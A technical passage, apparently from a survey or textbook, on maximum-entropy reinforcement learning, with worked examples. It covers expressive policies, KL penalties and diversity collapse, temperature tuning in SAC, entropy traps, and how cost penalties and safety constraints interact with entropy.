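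Dong, Cheng and Zhang (2025) add in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* that a Gaussian tends to settle on the peak with the highest estimated value. The agent then neglects options that look slightly worse, and may never discover that one of them is better. The Gaussian's restricted shape causes this, since GX-Chen and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible distribution can recover both peaks by minimising the same divergence.

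Haarnoja and colleagues had already avoided the Gaussian in 2017. Their soft Q-learning method trained a network to turn random noise into actions, using a rule that pushed the sampled actions towards high values and away from each other. They tested it on a point that starts at the centre of a plane with four goals placed symmetrically around it. The trained policy reached all four goals, and at positions between two goals its actions formed two separate clusters. DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy, settled on one goal at random.

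They also showed how keeping several options open can affect reward. A simulated snake earned reward for swimming in either direction, with a large bonus for crossing a finish line ahead of it. All the soft Q-learning runs eventually committed to swimming forward, while 20 per cent of the DDPG runs committed to swimming backward. In a maze where one of two identical-looking passages was blocked, every soft Q-learning run found the open one, compared with 60 per cent of DDPG runs. But DDPG differs from soft Q-learning in both its objective and the form of its policy, so these comparisons don't show which difference caused the results.

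Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching*, separated the effect of the entropy term from that of the policy's form on a four-goal task. A Gaussian policy trained with SAC ended at one goal despite its entropy term. Their *flow policy*, which carries a random starting point to an action along a learned velocity field, can represent several peaks. It also ended at one goal without the entropy term, but covered all four with it. On this task, the agent needed both the entropy term and a policy able to represent several good actions.

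More expressive policies have also improved scores on ordinary control tasks, though less consistently. Dong and colleagues used a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by removing noise in steps. It beat SAC and two other methods on four of six simulated-robot tasks and matched the best of them on the other two. When they removed future entropy from the critic, performance fell and varied more. Yu and colleagues had found that SAC often does as well or better without that term, so whether it helps may depend on the policy's form. The flow method of Li and colleagues averaged 6,987 on a humanoid walking task, against 4,623 for SAC, but on HalfCheetah one variant of the method scored slightly above SAC and the other scored below it.

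Training these policies is harder than training a Gaussian. The entropy term requires the probability density of each sampled action, and for a flow the program has to add up changes in density along the whole path. Li and colleagues found that a one-step estimate was badly off, but five steps were enough. A second difficulty, described in *DEFlow* (2026), is that sending the critic's gradient back through every sampling step takes a lot of computation, and the gradient can vanish or explode.

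Blessing, Celik and Neumann (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching*, avoid that backward pass. They sample actions from the current flow, compute the gradient of the critic's value around each one, add noise, and train the velocity field to match a target built from these gradients. In tests on 24 online tasks and 50 tasks that started from a policy trained on stored data, the method was competitive with or better than the strongest alternatives. They prove that the procedure stays at the best policy once it gets there, which does not guarantee that it will get there.

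### The optimum with a KL penalty

Designers who train language models usually start from a model that already writes well, and want to keep it close to that starting point. Let y be a whole answer, r(y) its reward, and π_ref the reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of weight β, the objective is

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Writing out the penalty shows how it relates to entropy:

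−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ_y π(y) ln π_ref(y).

The first part is an entropy term with temperature β. The second part lowers the objective when the policy favours answers that are improbable under the reference. If the reference is uniform over a fixed set of answers, the second part is a constant and only the entropy term matters. The same calculation as for the one-state problem gives the best policy:

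π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective also equals β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), so maximising it is the same as bringing the policy as close as possible to π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this for whole trajectories of an agent.

Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes Z and leaves

ln [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

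Training therefore adds the reward gap, divided by β, to the log-odds. Two groups of researchers have drawn nearly opposite conclusions about diversity from this result.

### Inference or collapse

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would change this. Korbak et al. call the result distribution collapse, and cite losses of fluency and variety in tasks from translation to writing code.

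They argue that the KL penalty makes training a form of Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They attribute the method's success to the KL term because reinforcement learning degenerates without it, while some methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. They acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

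*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the same formula. If the reference policy gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too, so it "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". This is correct if collapse means that some probabilities are exactly zero, but a positive probability can still be too small to matter, as with the lower bound on each probability in maximum-entropy training.

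GX-Chen and colleagues calculate how strongly the best policy favours the answer with the higher reward. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference, one has a reward of 1 and the other 0.5, and β is 0.1. The odds in the best policy are exp(0.5/0.1) = exp(5), or about 148 to 1, so the model gives the second answer 0.7 per cent of the time. At β = 1 the odds would be only 1.6 to 1. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, even a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds above 10⁴³ to 1. Ordinary entropy regularisation has the same problem, since the reference does not affect these odds.

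They find a different problem when rewards are equal, as they often are in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where every correct answer to a mathematics question typically earns 1. In the best policy, two correct answers then keep their reference odds, whatever the value of β. If one was 15 times as likely as the other before training, it still is. A plain entropy term over the same set of answers would make them equally likely.

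Korbak and colleagues consider this preservation of the original relative probabilities a strength. In their example of a dialogue system that must never curse, the ideal policy drops every answer that contains a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues see the same property as a weakness, because a rare correct answer stays rare. They call a policy diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability, which is a stricter standard than avoiding a degenerate distribution. The appropriate standard depends on whether the original relative probabilities are worth keeping. They may well be in ordinary conversation, but someone searching for an unusual proof or a new molecule would want to change them.

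When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer the policy favours. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a problem with two good regions. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1.0 but a much lower reference probability. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.132, and the simulated preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as expected. A designer could keep both by setting β near the predicted value, but with many good answers, generally no single β makes them all equally likely.

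They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of KL weights, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which was the likelier answer before training. The optimum explains why 1 should stay ahead, but it would also preserve the original share of 2s, so it does not fully explain these results. A run that ended on 2 moved away from the optimum altogether. Something in the training process must have concentrated the outputs further.

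*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the collapse to common outcomes receiving larger updates. A KL penalty counteracts this effect but needs careful tuning to overcome it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which cancels the advantage of being common and leads to probabilities proportional to reward. The KL penalty then only has to control how close the policy stays to the reference.

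An explicit KL penalty may matter less in practice than either side of the dispute assumes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that it often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a given distance from the reference. A model may therefore keep some variety because training ended early, even if the optimum it was approaching had very little.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards so that the optimum itself is diverse. Their method, MARA, takes the good answer z that is most likely under the reference and gives every other good answer y the reward

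r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

Putting this into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer gets the same probability. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs learned to produce both about equally often. On the chat prompts, one version of MARA raised the number of functionally distinct answers to 4.62, but its score for variety in meaning was 0.193, no better than with ordinary training. In one drug-design task, MARA found more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but a measure of broader structural variety did not improve (59 against 67). When every good answer is equally likely, a kind of answer with many good examples gets more total probability than a kind with few.

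### Rewarding diversity directly

A designer who cares about coverage can put coverage into the objective. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, consider an agent with no task reward and maximise

H(d_π) = −Σ_s d_π(s) ln d_π(s),

where d_π(s) is the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s. The agent now gains nothing from random choices as such, only from the places they lead to.

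This objective is harder to optimise than action entropy because it is not concave in the policy, so mixing two good policies state by state can produce a worse one. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state example. Suppose an agent enters a building and goes to room L, which leads to exits 1 and 2, or room R, which leads to exits 2 and 3. One policy chooses L two times in three and splits evenly between its exits, but always takes exit 3 from R. The other policy is its mirror image. Both use all three exits equally. If the agent averages their action probabilities at the entrance and in each room, it uses exit 2 only a quarter of the time and each of the others three-eighths of the time.

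The agent can avoid this by choosing one policy at the start of a run and following it to the end, which averages the two state distributions exactly. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm builds such a mixture. It estimates how often the current mixture visits each state, assigns higher rewards to rarely visited states, trains a new policy on those rewards, and adds it to the mixture with a small weight. They prove that this comes within any chosen error ε of the maximum if the visit estimates and the new policies are accurate enough. For state entropy, their bound on the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of states divided by ε². Visiting many states does not by itself accomplish a task, and later work combines state entropy with rewards or cost limits.

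Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train a set of policies to do one task in ways that are as different as possible, provided each policy earns at least a chosen share of the best achievable return. They describe each policy by its average *features*, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints, and reward it for differing from the policy most similar to it. In one version, this reward falls to zero once the two policies are a set distance apart, so that training can focus on the task.

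The first policy trains on the task reward alone and provides the estimate of the best return. Each of the others maximises diversity under the constraint that it earns a required share of that return. A Lagrange multiplier on its task reward adjusts to enforce the constraint.

On a task that rewarded a simulated two-legged robot only for standing, DOMiNO found high-reward policies that stood on both legs or on either one, held the free leg forward or backward, spread the legs apart, or stamped. Zahavy and colleagues also report that the set of policies was robust to changes in the environment and the robot's body. Their experiments show that DOMiNO works, but they did not compare it with other diversity methods.

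In the maze, DOMiNO could return one policy for each corridor. Both policies could be deterministic, with zero action entropy, and together they would still provide both routes. But this depends on whether the features distinguish the corridors. If the features recorded only the agent's lane, two policies that took different lanes of the left corridor would count as diverse, and both would fail if something blocked that corridor.

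## How the temperature is set and what goes wrong at each extreme

The designer has to choose the temperature α, which is the weight on the entropy term. The right value depends on the size of the rewards, which varies between tasks and changes as the agent improves. If α is too low, the entropy term has almost no effect. If it is too high, the agent neglects its task, and in some problems it learns to avoid the states where it could succeed.

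### The two limits

At the depot, the delivery robot's shortcut has a return of 9, each aisle 8.1 and parking 0. Assume again that the robot has no further decisions to make after this choice. The maximum-entropy policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(return/α).

| α | Shortcut | Each aisle | Park | Entropy (nats) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.01% | about 0% | 0.002 | 9.00 |
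| 1 | 55.1% | 22.4% | under 0.01% | 1.00 | 8.60 |
| 10 | 30.9% | 28.3% | 12.6% | 1.34 | 7.36 |
| 100 | 25.7% | 25.4% | 23.5% | 1.39 | 6.43 |

As α approaches zero, the shortcut's lead divided by α grows without limit, and the probability of taking the shortcut approaches one. As α grows, every difference divided by α shrinks towards zero, and the policy approaches a uniform choice. At α = 100 the robot parks on almost a quarter of its trips, although parking earns nothing.

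Only the ratio of return to α appears in the formula, so if the reward for a delivery were 100 instead of 10, the robot at α = 1 would behave as in the row for α = 0.1. With an entropy term, multiplying every reward by ten can make a varied policy nearly deterministic, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it leaves the best policy unchanged. *Soft Actor-Critic* therefore drops α from its formulas and sets the temperature by scaling the rewards.

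The same paper compares several reward scales on a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit them. With large rewards the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and settled in a poor local optimum. The best scale differed from task to task, and it was the only setting that needed tuning.

### Fixed and scheduled temperatures

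The simplest choice is a constant α, found by trial and error for each task. But Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the same α can produce very different amounts of randomness early and late in training, because the rewards an agent collects depend on how good its policy is.

Designers can instead start with a high α and lower it on a schedule, called *annealing*. The entropy term then helps early in training and disappears by the end, leaving the original task objective. This worked on the small grid that Ahmed and colleagues studied, but the designer has to guess how fast to lower α.

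Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, trained PPO on five difficult simulated tasks, including a humanoid turning cartwheels and a robot dog crossing a balance beam. They tested the best fixed entropy coefficient for each task, hand-designed schedules, and a method that trains many agents in parallel and adapts their coefficients to their returns. The fixed coefficient did better than either alternative. They suggest that changing the coefficient also changes the objective the agent is learning to optimise.

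Even the tuned agents used entropy unhelpfully. On two tasks, the spread of their actions fell at first and then grew again, although their performance had stopped improving. Yan and colleagues attribute this to joints that hardly affected the task, where the agent could increase entropy without hurting performance.

### Learning the temperature

Haarnoja and colleagues let the designer specify a minimum average entropy and adjust α automatically to meet it. The derivation is easiest with one state. The agent looks for the policy that

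maximises Σₐ π(a) r(a), subject to H(π) ≥ H̄,

where H̄ is the required entropy. The Lagrangian is

L(π, α) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) + α [H(π) − H̄], with α ≥ 0.

Suppose an opponent chooses α to make L as small as possible. If the policy meets the requirement, the opponent's best choice makes the last term zero, so L equals the expected reward. If the policy falls short, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising α. The best policy against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

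Because expected reward is linear in the probabilities and entropy is concave, the opponent can also choose α first without changing the answer, provided H̄ is below the maximum entropy. This reversed problem is the *dual*. For a given α, the best policy is the familiar softmax π_α, and the derivative of the maximised L with respect to α is H(π_α) − H̄. Gradient descent on α gives the update

α ← α − η [H(π_α) − H̄],

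where η is the step size. Entropy above the requirement lowers α, and entropy below it raises α. SAC estimates the entropy from sampled actions, so its temperature loss is

J(α) = average of [−α ln π(a|s) − α H̄].

The temperature is thus a Lagrange multiplier, like λ for a cost limit, and the two can push the policy in opposite directions when a designer uses both.

Suppose the delivery robot's policy must have an entropy of 0.5 nats. α starts at 1, η is 0.5, and the robot adopts the exact softmax policy after each change in α.

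| Update | α | Entropy | Entropy minus 0.5 | New α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

At α = 0.36 the entropy is 0.50 nats. The robot takes the shortcut on 86 per cent of its trips and each aisle on 7 per cent. If every reward were ten times larger, α would settle at about 3.6 and the policy would be the same, so the designer no longer has to correct for reward scale.

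For tasks with many steps, Haarnoja and colleagues derive a temperature for each step, working backwards from the last. Their implementation uses a single α instead, and alternates small updates to the critic, the actor and α without fully optimising any of them. The convergence theory for such alternating updates assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but the method worked well on all their benchmark tasks without α being tuned separately for each.

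### A minimum that acts as a target

The designer still has to choose H̄. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (Kobayashi, 2023) gives the usual value for continuous actions as −1 nat per action dimension. For a Gaussian, this means a standard deviation of about 0.09 on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. For discrete actions, one version of SAC uses 98 per cent of the maximum entropy, which would be 1.36 nats for the delivery robot's four choices. Reaching this would take an α of about 14, and the robot would park on 15 per cent of its trips.

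Formally, H̄ is a minimum, but as long as entropy is above H̄, the update keeps lowering α, and maximising reward then reduces entropy further. Entropy can stay above H̄ only if α reaches zero first. Kobayashi concludes that the usual update treats the inequality as an equality. In six simulated tasks, the entropy of ordinary SAC stayed close to the required minimum. SAC with a learned temperature therefore does not keep its policy as random as the task allows, and Kobayashi argues that a designer who wants constant entropy could instead fix the noise in advance.

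Haarnoja and colleagues expected the constraint to bind, because the best policy without it is deterministic and any extra randomness reduces reward, so this is not an error in the derivation. They and Kobayashi disagree about the designer's goal. The dual problem maximises return at a set level of randomness, whereas Kobayashi wants the policy to be more random wherever the task allows it.

The proposed remedy adds a non-negative *slack variable* Δ(s), which a neural network learns for each state. The temperature then steers the policy's entropy towards H̄ + Δ(s). If the entropy differs from this sum by more than a set tolerance, training adjusts Δ(s) to close the gap. Otherwise, it slowly reduces Δ(s) towards zero to test whether less slack is enough for that state.

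Kobayashi trained 24 agents per method on each task and then replaced between 5 and 20 per cent of their actions with small random ones. The agents with the slack variable had higher entropy and generally coped better with this interference. Without interference, they sometimes had lower returns than ordinary SAC, most clearly on one version of HalfCheetah. On a real robot arm, the slack-variable method also averaged a higher return when a person pushed the arm (19.5 against 6.6), but the standard deviations were 51 and 72, so this is weak evidence.

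### One target for different states

A robot threading a needle needs less randomness than one crossing an empty room. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore constrain the policy's average entropy across states, so that it can be precise in some and random in others. However, their method still uses a single temperature, α, and keeps the same entropy target throughout training. Yan and colleagues note that a fixed target can be too low for early exploration and too high for fine control later.

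Angloher, Banik and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal operation of cryogenic calorimeters through deep reinforcement learning*, ran into the second difficulty when they used SAC to tune detectors for a dark-matter search. They illustrate it with an agent that earns a reward equal to its height on a mountain with a gentle slope on one side and a cliff on the other. In their test, the critic learned the mountain's shape almost perfectly and correctly placed the highest value at the peak. But the centre of the policy settled some way down the gentle slope, because a Gaussian of fixed width centred on the peak would send many actions over the cliff.

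This position is sensible for an agent that samples its actions. In use, however, designers often switch the noise off and take the policy's mean action, which *Soft Actor-Critic* found generally gave higher returns. In the mountain example, the mean is the wrong action even though the critic assigns a higher value to the right one. Angloher and colleagues solved this in simulation by annealing the target entropy instead of α. The target began at the entropy of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.088, which fell to a twentieth of that value by the end of training. On the real detectors they kept the target constant, and the agent still performed comparably to human experts.

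### Entropy traps

A high temperature can make an agent choose a bad outcome, as well as add randomness to a good policy. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show this with a small problem in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. The agent starts in a state s₀ and picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state it picks again, earning 1 for a number between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 for anything else. In the bad state every choice earns −1.

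An agent that only maximises reward goes to the good state, picks a number near 0 and earns 1. For a maximum-entropy agent, the soft value of each state is α times the logarithm of the integral of exp(r/α) over all actions. At α = 1 this gives

V(good) = ln(0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰) = −0.609

V(bad) = ln(2 e⁻¹) = −0.307.

The discount factor of 0.99 applies once, between s₀ and the next state, so at s₀ choosing the good state is worth −0.603 and choosing the bad state is worth more, at −0.304. The bad state's reward is 2 lower, but the agent can act completely at random there, which gives it an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Success in the good state requires staying within a tenth of the action range, which limits entropy to ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats. The entropy difference of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, outweighs the lost reward.

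The temperature at which the two states are equally attractive follows from

1 + α ln 0.2 = −1 + α ln 2,

so α = 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. (The −20 contributes almost nothing here, and the discount affects both sides equally.) Above this temperature the agent prefers the bad state. A lower α removes this particular trap, but since only the ratio of reward to α matters, shrinking all the rewards by the same factor brings it back.

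At α = 1 the exact policy would only mildly prefer the bad state, choosing it 57 per cent of the time for an average reward of about −0.15. In the experiment SAC did much worse, because its single Gaussian centred on the bad half of the range and almost every run ended there. The Gaussian also lowered the value of the good state, because it narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.027 to avoid the −20 penalty, which reduced its entropy to about −2.2 nats. PPO without an entropy bonus learned the correct policy.

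More exploration would not have helped SAC, because the failure is in the objective and remains after training has converged. The bad state has the higher soft value even when every reward and transition is known, so better data would only reinforce that ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic on the same experience without counting entropy, and it correctly valued the good state more highly.

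The agent falls into the trap so easily because the return counts future entropy. With only an entropy bonus at each step, an agent at α = 1 would choose the good state 88 per cent of the time. It would prefer the bad state only above α = 4.7, where it acts so randomly that it misses the narrow target in the good state nearly one time in ten.

### How general the trap is

Zhang and colleagues prove that one can add such a trap to any MDP with continuous actions. Take any state s, and place a new intermediate state between s and each state that can follow it. In the intermediate state, some actions lead on to the original next state and the others lead to a dead end. If the actions that lead on have total width A₁ and value Q₁, and the others have width A₂ and value Q₂, the soft value of the intermediate state is

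α ln(A₁ exp(Q₁/α) + A₂ exp(Q₂/α)).

This can take any value, depending on the choice of widths and the reward at the dead end. The maximum-entropy policy at s can therefore follow any distribution, while the policy in the other original states stays the same. A suitable reward for the actions that lead onward also keeps the ordinary optimal policy the same. With traps at every state, the maximum-entropy optimum earns only what the worst policy earned in the original problem, although the best achievable return is unchanged.

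This shows that maximum-entropy training does not guarantee a good return in general, but it doesn't show how often real tasks contain traps. The result also depends on continuous actions. With K discrete actions, total discounted entropy lies between zero and ln K/(1 − γ). The maximum-entropy policy must score at least as well on the combined objective as the best deterministic policy, so its return can be lower by at most α ln K/(1 − γ). Continuous actions have no such limit, because the entropy of a precise policy can fall without bound. Even the discrete limit can be loose. With four actions and γ = 0.99, it is 139 times α.

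### Tests on vehicles and robots

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in three simulated control tasks that require precise actions. A fast vehicle had to follow a curved track, a quadrotor had to fly along a path, and a four-legged robot with eight joints had to walk. They trained SAC at α = 0.2 and PPO without an entropy bonus, with five runs each. PPO did better on all three. SAC learned a simplified version of the quadrotor task quickly, where it controlled only thrust and pitch, but always failed when it had to control all four rotors separately.

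SAC and PPO differ in many ways that could explain their different behaviour, so the researchers examined individual decisions. In one, the vehicle was about to leave the track. SAC's soft values were high across a broad range of actions, and its policy steered further off course. A critic trained on the same stored experience without entropy gave high values only to a small region of actions that steered back towards the track, and PPO chose an action in that region. The quadrotor showed a similar pattern.

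They then changed SAC so that it could ignore future entropy where this was misleading. The variant, SAC-AdaEnt, trains one critic with entropy and one without. At each state it samples several actions and compares the two critics' values for them. If the values are similar enough, the actor learns from the usual critic; otherwise it learns from the one without entropy. The actor keeps its own entropy term in both cases, so where the values differ too much, the method works like Yu and colleagues' SACLite, which uses a critic without entropy at every state. The table gives average returns and standard deviations, including those for Hopper, on which SAC normally does well.

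| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, learned α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The quadrotor result is the clearest evidence that future entropy was harmful. The averages also improved on the vehicle task, but the runs varied so much that the size of the gain is uncertain. Automatically tuning α helped with the vehicle but hurt with the quadrotor, as one might expect from a method that changes the temperature everywhere at once. Zhang and colleagues offer AdaEnt as a test of their explanation, not as a practical algorithm, because reliably comparing the critics is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

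The same distortion of values can be useful. In another task, an agent had to get around a wall to reach its goal. PPO moved towards the goal, stopped in front of the wall and became less and less random, although it estimated higher values for actions that led around either end. SAC's entropy term kept a wider range of actions attractive, and SAC found the way round. It also outperformed PPO on Hopper and on balancing a two-link arm. A designer who lowers α to avoid traps therefore risks the premature convergence that the entropy term is meant to prevent.

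### Limits built into the policy

Some recent methods leave entropy out of the objective and guarantee randomness through the form of the policy instead. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) does this in the network's last layer, with a method called ERA. For a Gaussian policy, the network outputs a mean and weights that sum to one. A fixed formula uses the weights to divide a set amount of entropy among the action dimensions.

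Suppose a vehicle has two controls, steering and throttle, with total entropy set to −2 nats and a maximum standard deviation of 1 for each control. With equal weights, both standard deviations are 0.089. With weights of 0.9 for steering and 0.1 for throttle, they are 0.013 and 0.62 respectively. The network can be precise where the task requires it, as long as it is random elsewhere. Keeping actions within their permitted range lowers the entropy slightly, so the method raises the set total to compensate.

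On four simulated humanoid and dog tasks, SAC with ERA outperformed ordinary SAC at every target entropy that Kang and colleagues tried. It also outperformed SAC with no entropy term, which they attribute to the lack of exploration without that term. They designed a separate version of ERA for language models, where most tokens need to be almost certain and a minimum entropy for each token would corrupt the text.

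Since the critic no longer includes entropy, it doesn't value a state more highly for letting the agent act at random. But requiring a minimum entropy in every state can still lead the agent to a bad state. In the problem of Zhang and colleagues, a minimum of −1 nat would force a standard deviation of at least 0.089 in the good state. At 0.089, the agent would miss the narrow target about 26 per cent of the time and average −4.5, so the bad state, at −1, really would be the better choice.

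Yan and colleagues avoid a permanent minimum by tying it to success. Their method, GAGE, keeps the standard deviation of each action at or above

σ₀ (1 − g),

where g is the agent's current share of the best possible score on the task. An agent that has achieved nothing must keep exploring, and one that has nearly succeeded may become almost deterministic. For discrete actions, GAGE limits the difference between the largest and smallest logit, which keeps every action's probability above a known floor.

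With σ₀ = 0.5, PPO with GAGE solved all five robot tasks, while PPO with default settings failed. Tuning the entropy coefficient for each task helped PPO on four of them, but PPO still did worse than it did with GAGE. The gains were smaller with SAC on 12 humanoid tasks, where GAGE was clearly better on three and similar on most of the others, though it learned to walk and run in 40 per cent of the training steps that the best alternative needed.

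GAGE requires the best possible return as an input, and the designer has to estimate it when it is unknown. Yan and colleagues tested estimates from a tenth to ten times the return of tuned PPO. On four of the five tasks, estimates of a quarter of that return or less made the agent stop exploring too early, and it learned nothing useful. An estimate of ten times that return kept the agent too random to finish learning. The method worked with a wide range of estimates between these extremes, so a rough estimate may be easier to supply than a good temperature.

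## What a penalty does to an entropy-regularised policy

The maximum-entropy policy is a softmax of action values divided by the temperature, so one can calculate exactly how a penalty changes it. The change depends at least as much on how many good actions are left unpenalised as on the size of the penalty.

### The penalised softmax

Take one state again, and let each action a have a reward r(a) and a cost c(a), with penalty weight λ. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost plus α times entropy. The solution is the same as before, with r − λc in place of r:

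π(a) = exp((r(a) − λc(a))/α) / Σ_b exp((r(b) − λc(b))/α).

The penalty multiplies the odds of action a relative to any unpenalised action by exp(−λc(a)/α). If the penalty λc is 2 and α is 0.5, this factor is exp(−4), so the action becomes about 55 times less likely relative to unpenalised actions. The odds between two actions with the same penalty, or with none, don't change. An equal penalty on every action in a state therefore leaves the action probabilities there unchanged, but it lowers the state's value and so discourages the agent from going there.

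Suppose four actions A, B, C and D earn 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the temperature is 0.5.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 7.9% | 1.27 |
| 2 on A | 1.2% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 12.9% | 1.04 |
| 2 on A, B and C | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 82.5% | 0.65 |
| 5 on A, B and C | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 99.95% | 0.005 |

When only A carries a penalty, its probability moves to B, C and D in proportion to what they already had. Even an infinite penalty on A would leave 0.99 nats of entropy, because B and C remain equally good. A small penalty on A can raise entropy. For example, a penalty of 0.2 makes A equal to B and C and raises entropy to 1.30 nats. If A, B and C all carry a penalty of 5, the policy almost always chooses D, the weakest action, even at the same temperature.

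### What a higher temperature costs

The designer could respond by raising α. With a penalty of 5, this has very different effects in the two cases.

| α | Entropy, A penalised | Choices of A | Entropy, A, B and C penalised | Choices of A, B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.003% | 0.005 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.3% | 0.20 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 3.2% | 0.85 | 25.6% |
| 5 | 1.33 | 11.7% | 1.30 | 55.8% |

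If only A is penalised, most of the entropy comes from choices among B, C and D, and the designer has little reason to raise α. But if every action except D is penalised, the policy can only have entropy by sometimes taking a penalised action. To return to 0.85 nats, it has to take one on a quarter of all choices.

Raising λ along with α can keep violations low. To keep A one hundredth as probable as D, the penalty has to equal their reward difference plus α ln 100, or 0.8 + 4.6α. That is 3.1 at α = 0.5 and 10.0 at α = 2. But rewards are still divided by the larger α, so when several actions are free of penalty, the policy moves towards a uniform choice among them. When only D is free, the policy's entropy stays low because the larger penalty offsets the higher temperature.

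### The ceiling on safe entropy

A policy that never breaks a hard constraint can give positive probability only to allowed actions. If there are m of them, the most random choice is uniform, so

H(π(·|s)) ≤ ln m.

A policy with m allowed actions has an entropy of at most ln m, which is zero at every temperature when only one action is allowed. With continuous actions, the limit is the logarithm of the width of the allowed range, which is negative when the width is less than 1.

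A designer who tolerates a few violations gets a slightly higher ceiling. Suppose m actions are allowed, n are not, and the policy may take the disallowed ones with total probability at most ε. As long as ε is no larger than n/(m + n), entropy can reach at most

−ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) + (1 − ε) ln m + ε ln n.

The first two terms are the entropy of choosing between the two groups, and the remaining terms are the entropy of choosing uniformly within each group. With one safe action, three unsafe ones and ε = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.25 nats.

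Default settings can exceed these ceilings. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) describes a target of 98 per cent of maximum entropy as typical for discrete actions. With four actions, that target is 1.36 nats. If one of the four is forbidden in every state, no safe policy can exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats. With any number of actions up to 17, forbidding one everywhere makes the default unattainable unless the designer recalculates it from the allowed actions. The default is questionable even without constraints. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* that in most environments no good policy is that random.

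### Why constraints repel the policy

The ceiling applies to each state, but a maximum-entropy agent's objective also counts the entropy it can collect later. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) analyses this objective when the agent must avoid a set of failure states. In the paper, a state is *viable* if some policy can avoid failure from there forever. A car speeding towards a wall a metre away has not crashed, but its state is no longer viable. A viable action leads from a viable state to another viable state, and a safe policy can choose only viable actions.

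States close to danger tend to have fewer viable actions and therefore a lower ceiling. Suppose the delivery robot can reach an exit by two corridors. In one, a loading pit lies alongside for three moves, and on each of them the robot may use only three of the four lanes. The other corridor has four safe lanes all the way but earns 0.5 less. Every permitted lane leads on, the rest of the trip is identical, and there is no discounting. The log-odds of taking the corridor beside the pit are then

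0.5/α − 3 ln(4/3) = 0.5/α − 0.86.

At α = 0.3 the robot goes past the pit on 69 per cent of its trips, and at α = 1 on 41 per cent. Above α = 0.58 it is more likely to take the longer corridor, even though the ban already makes the pit impossible to enter. However high α is, the share of trips past the pit never falls below about 30 per cent, because avoiding that corridor completely would reduce the policy's entropy at the fork.

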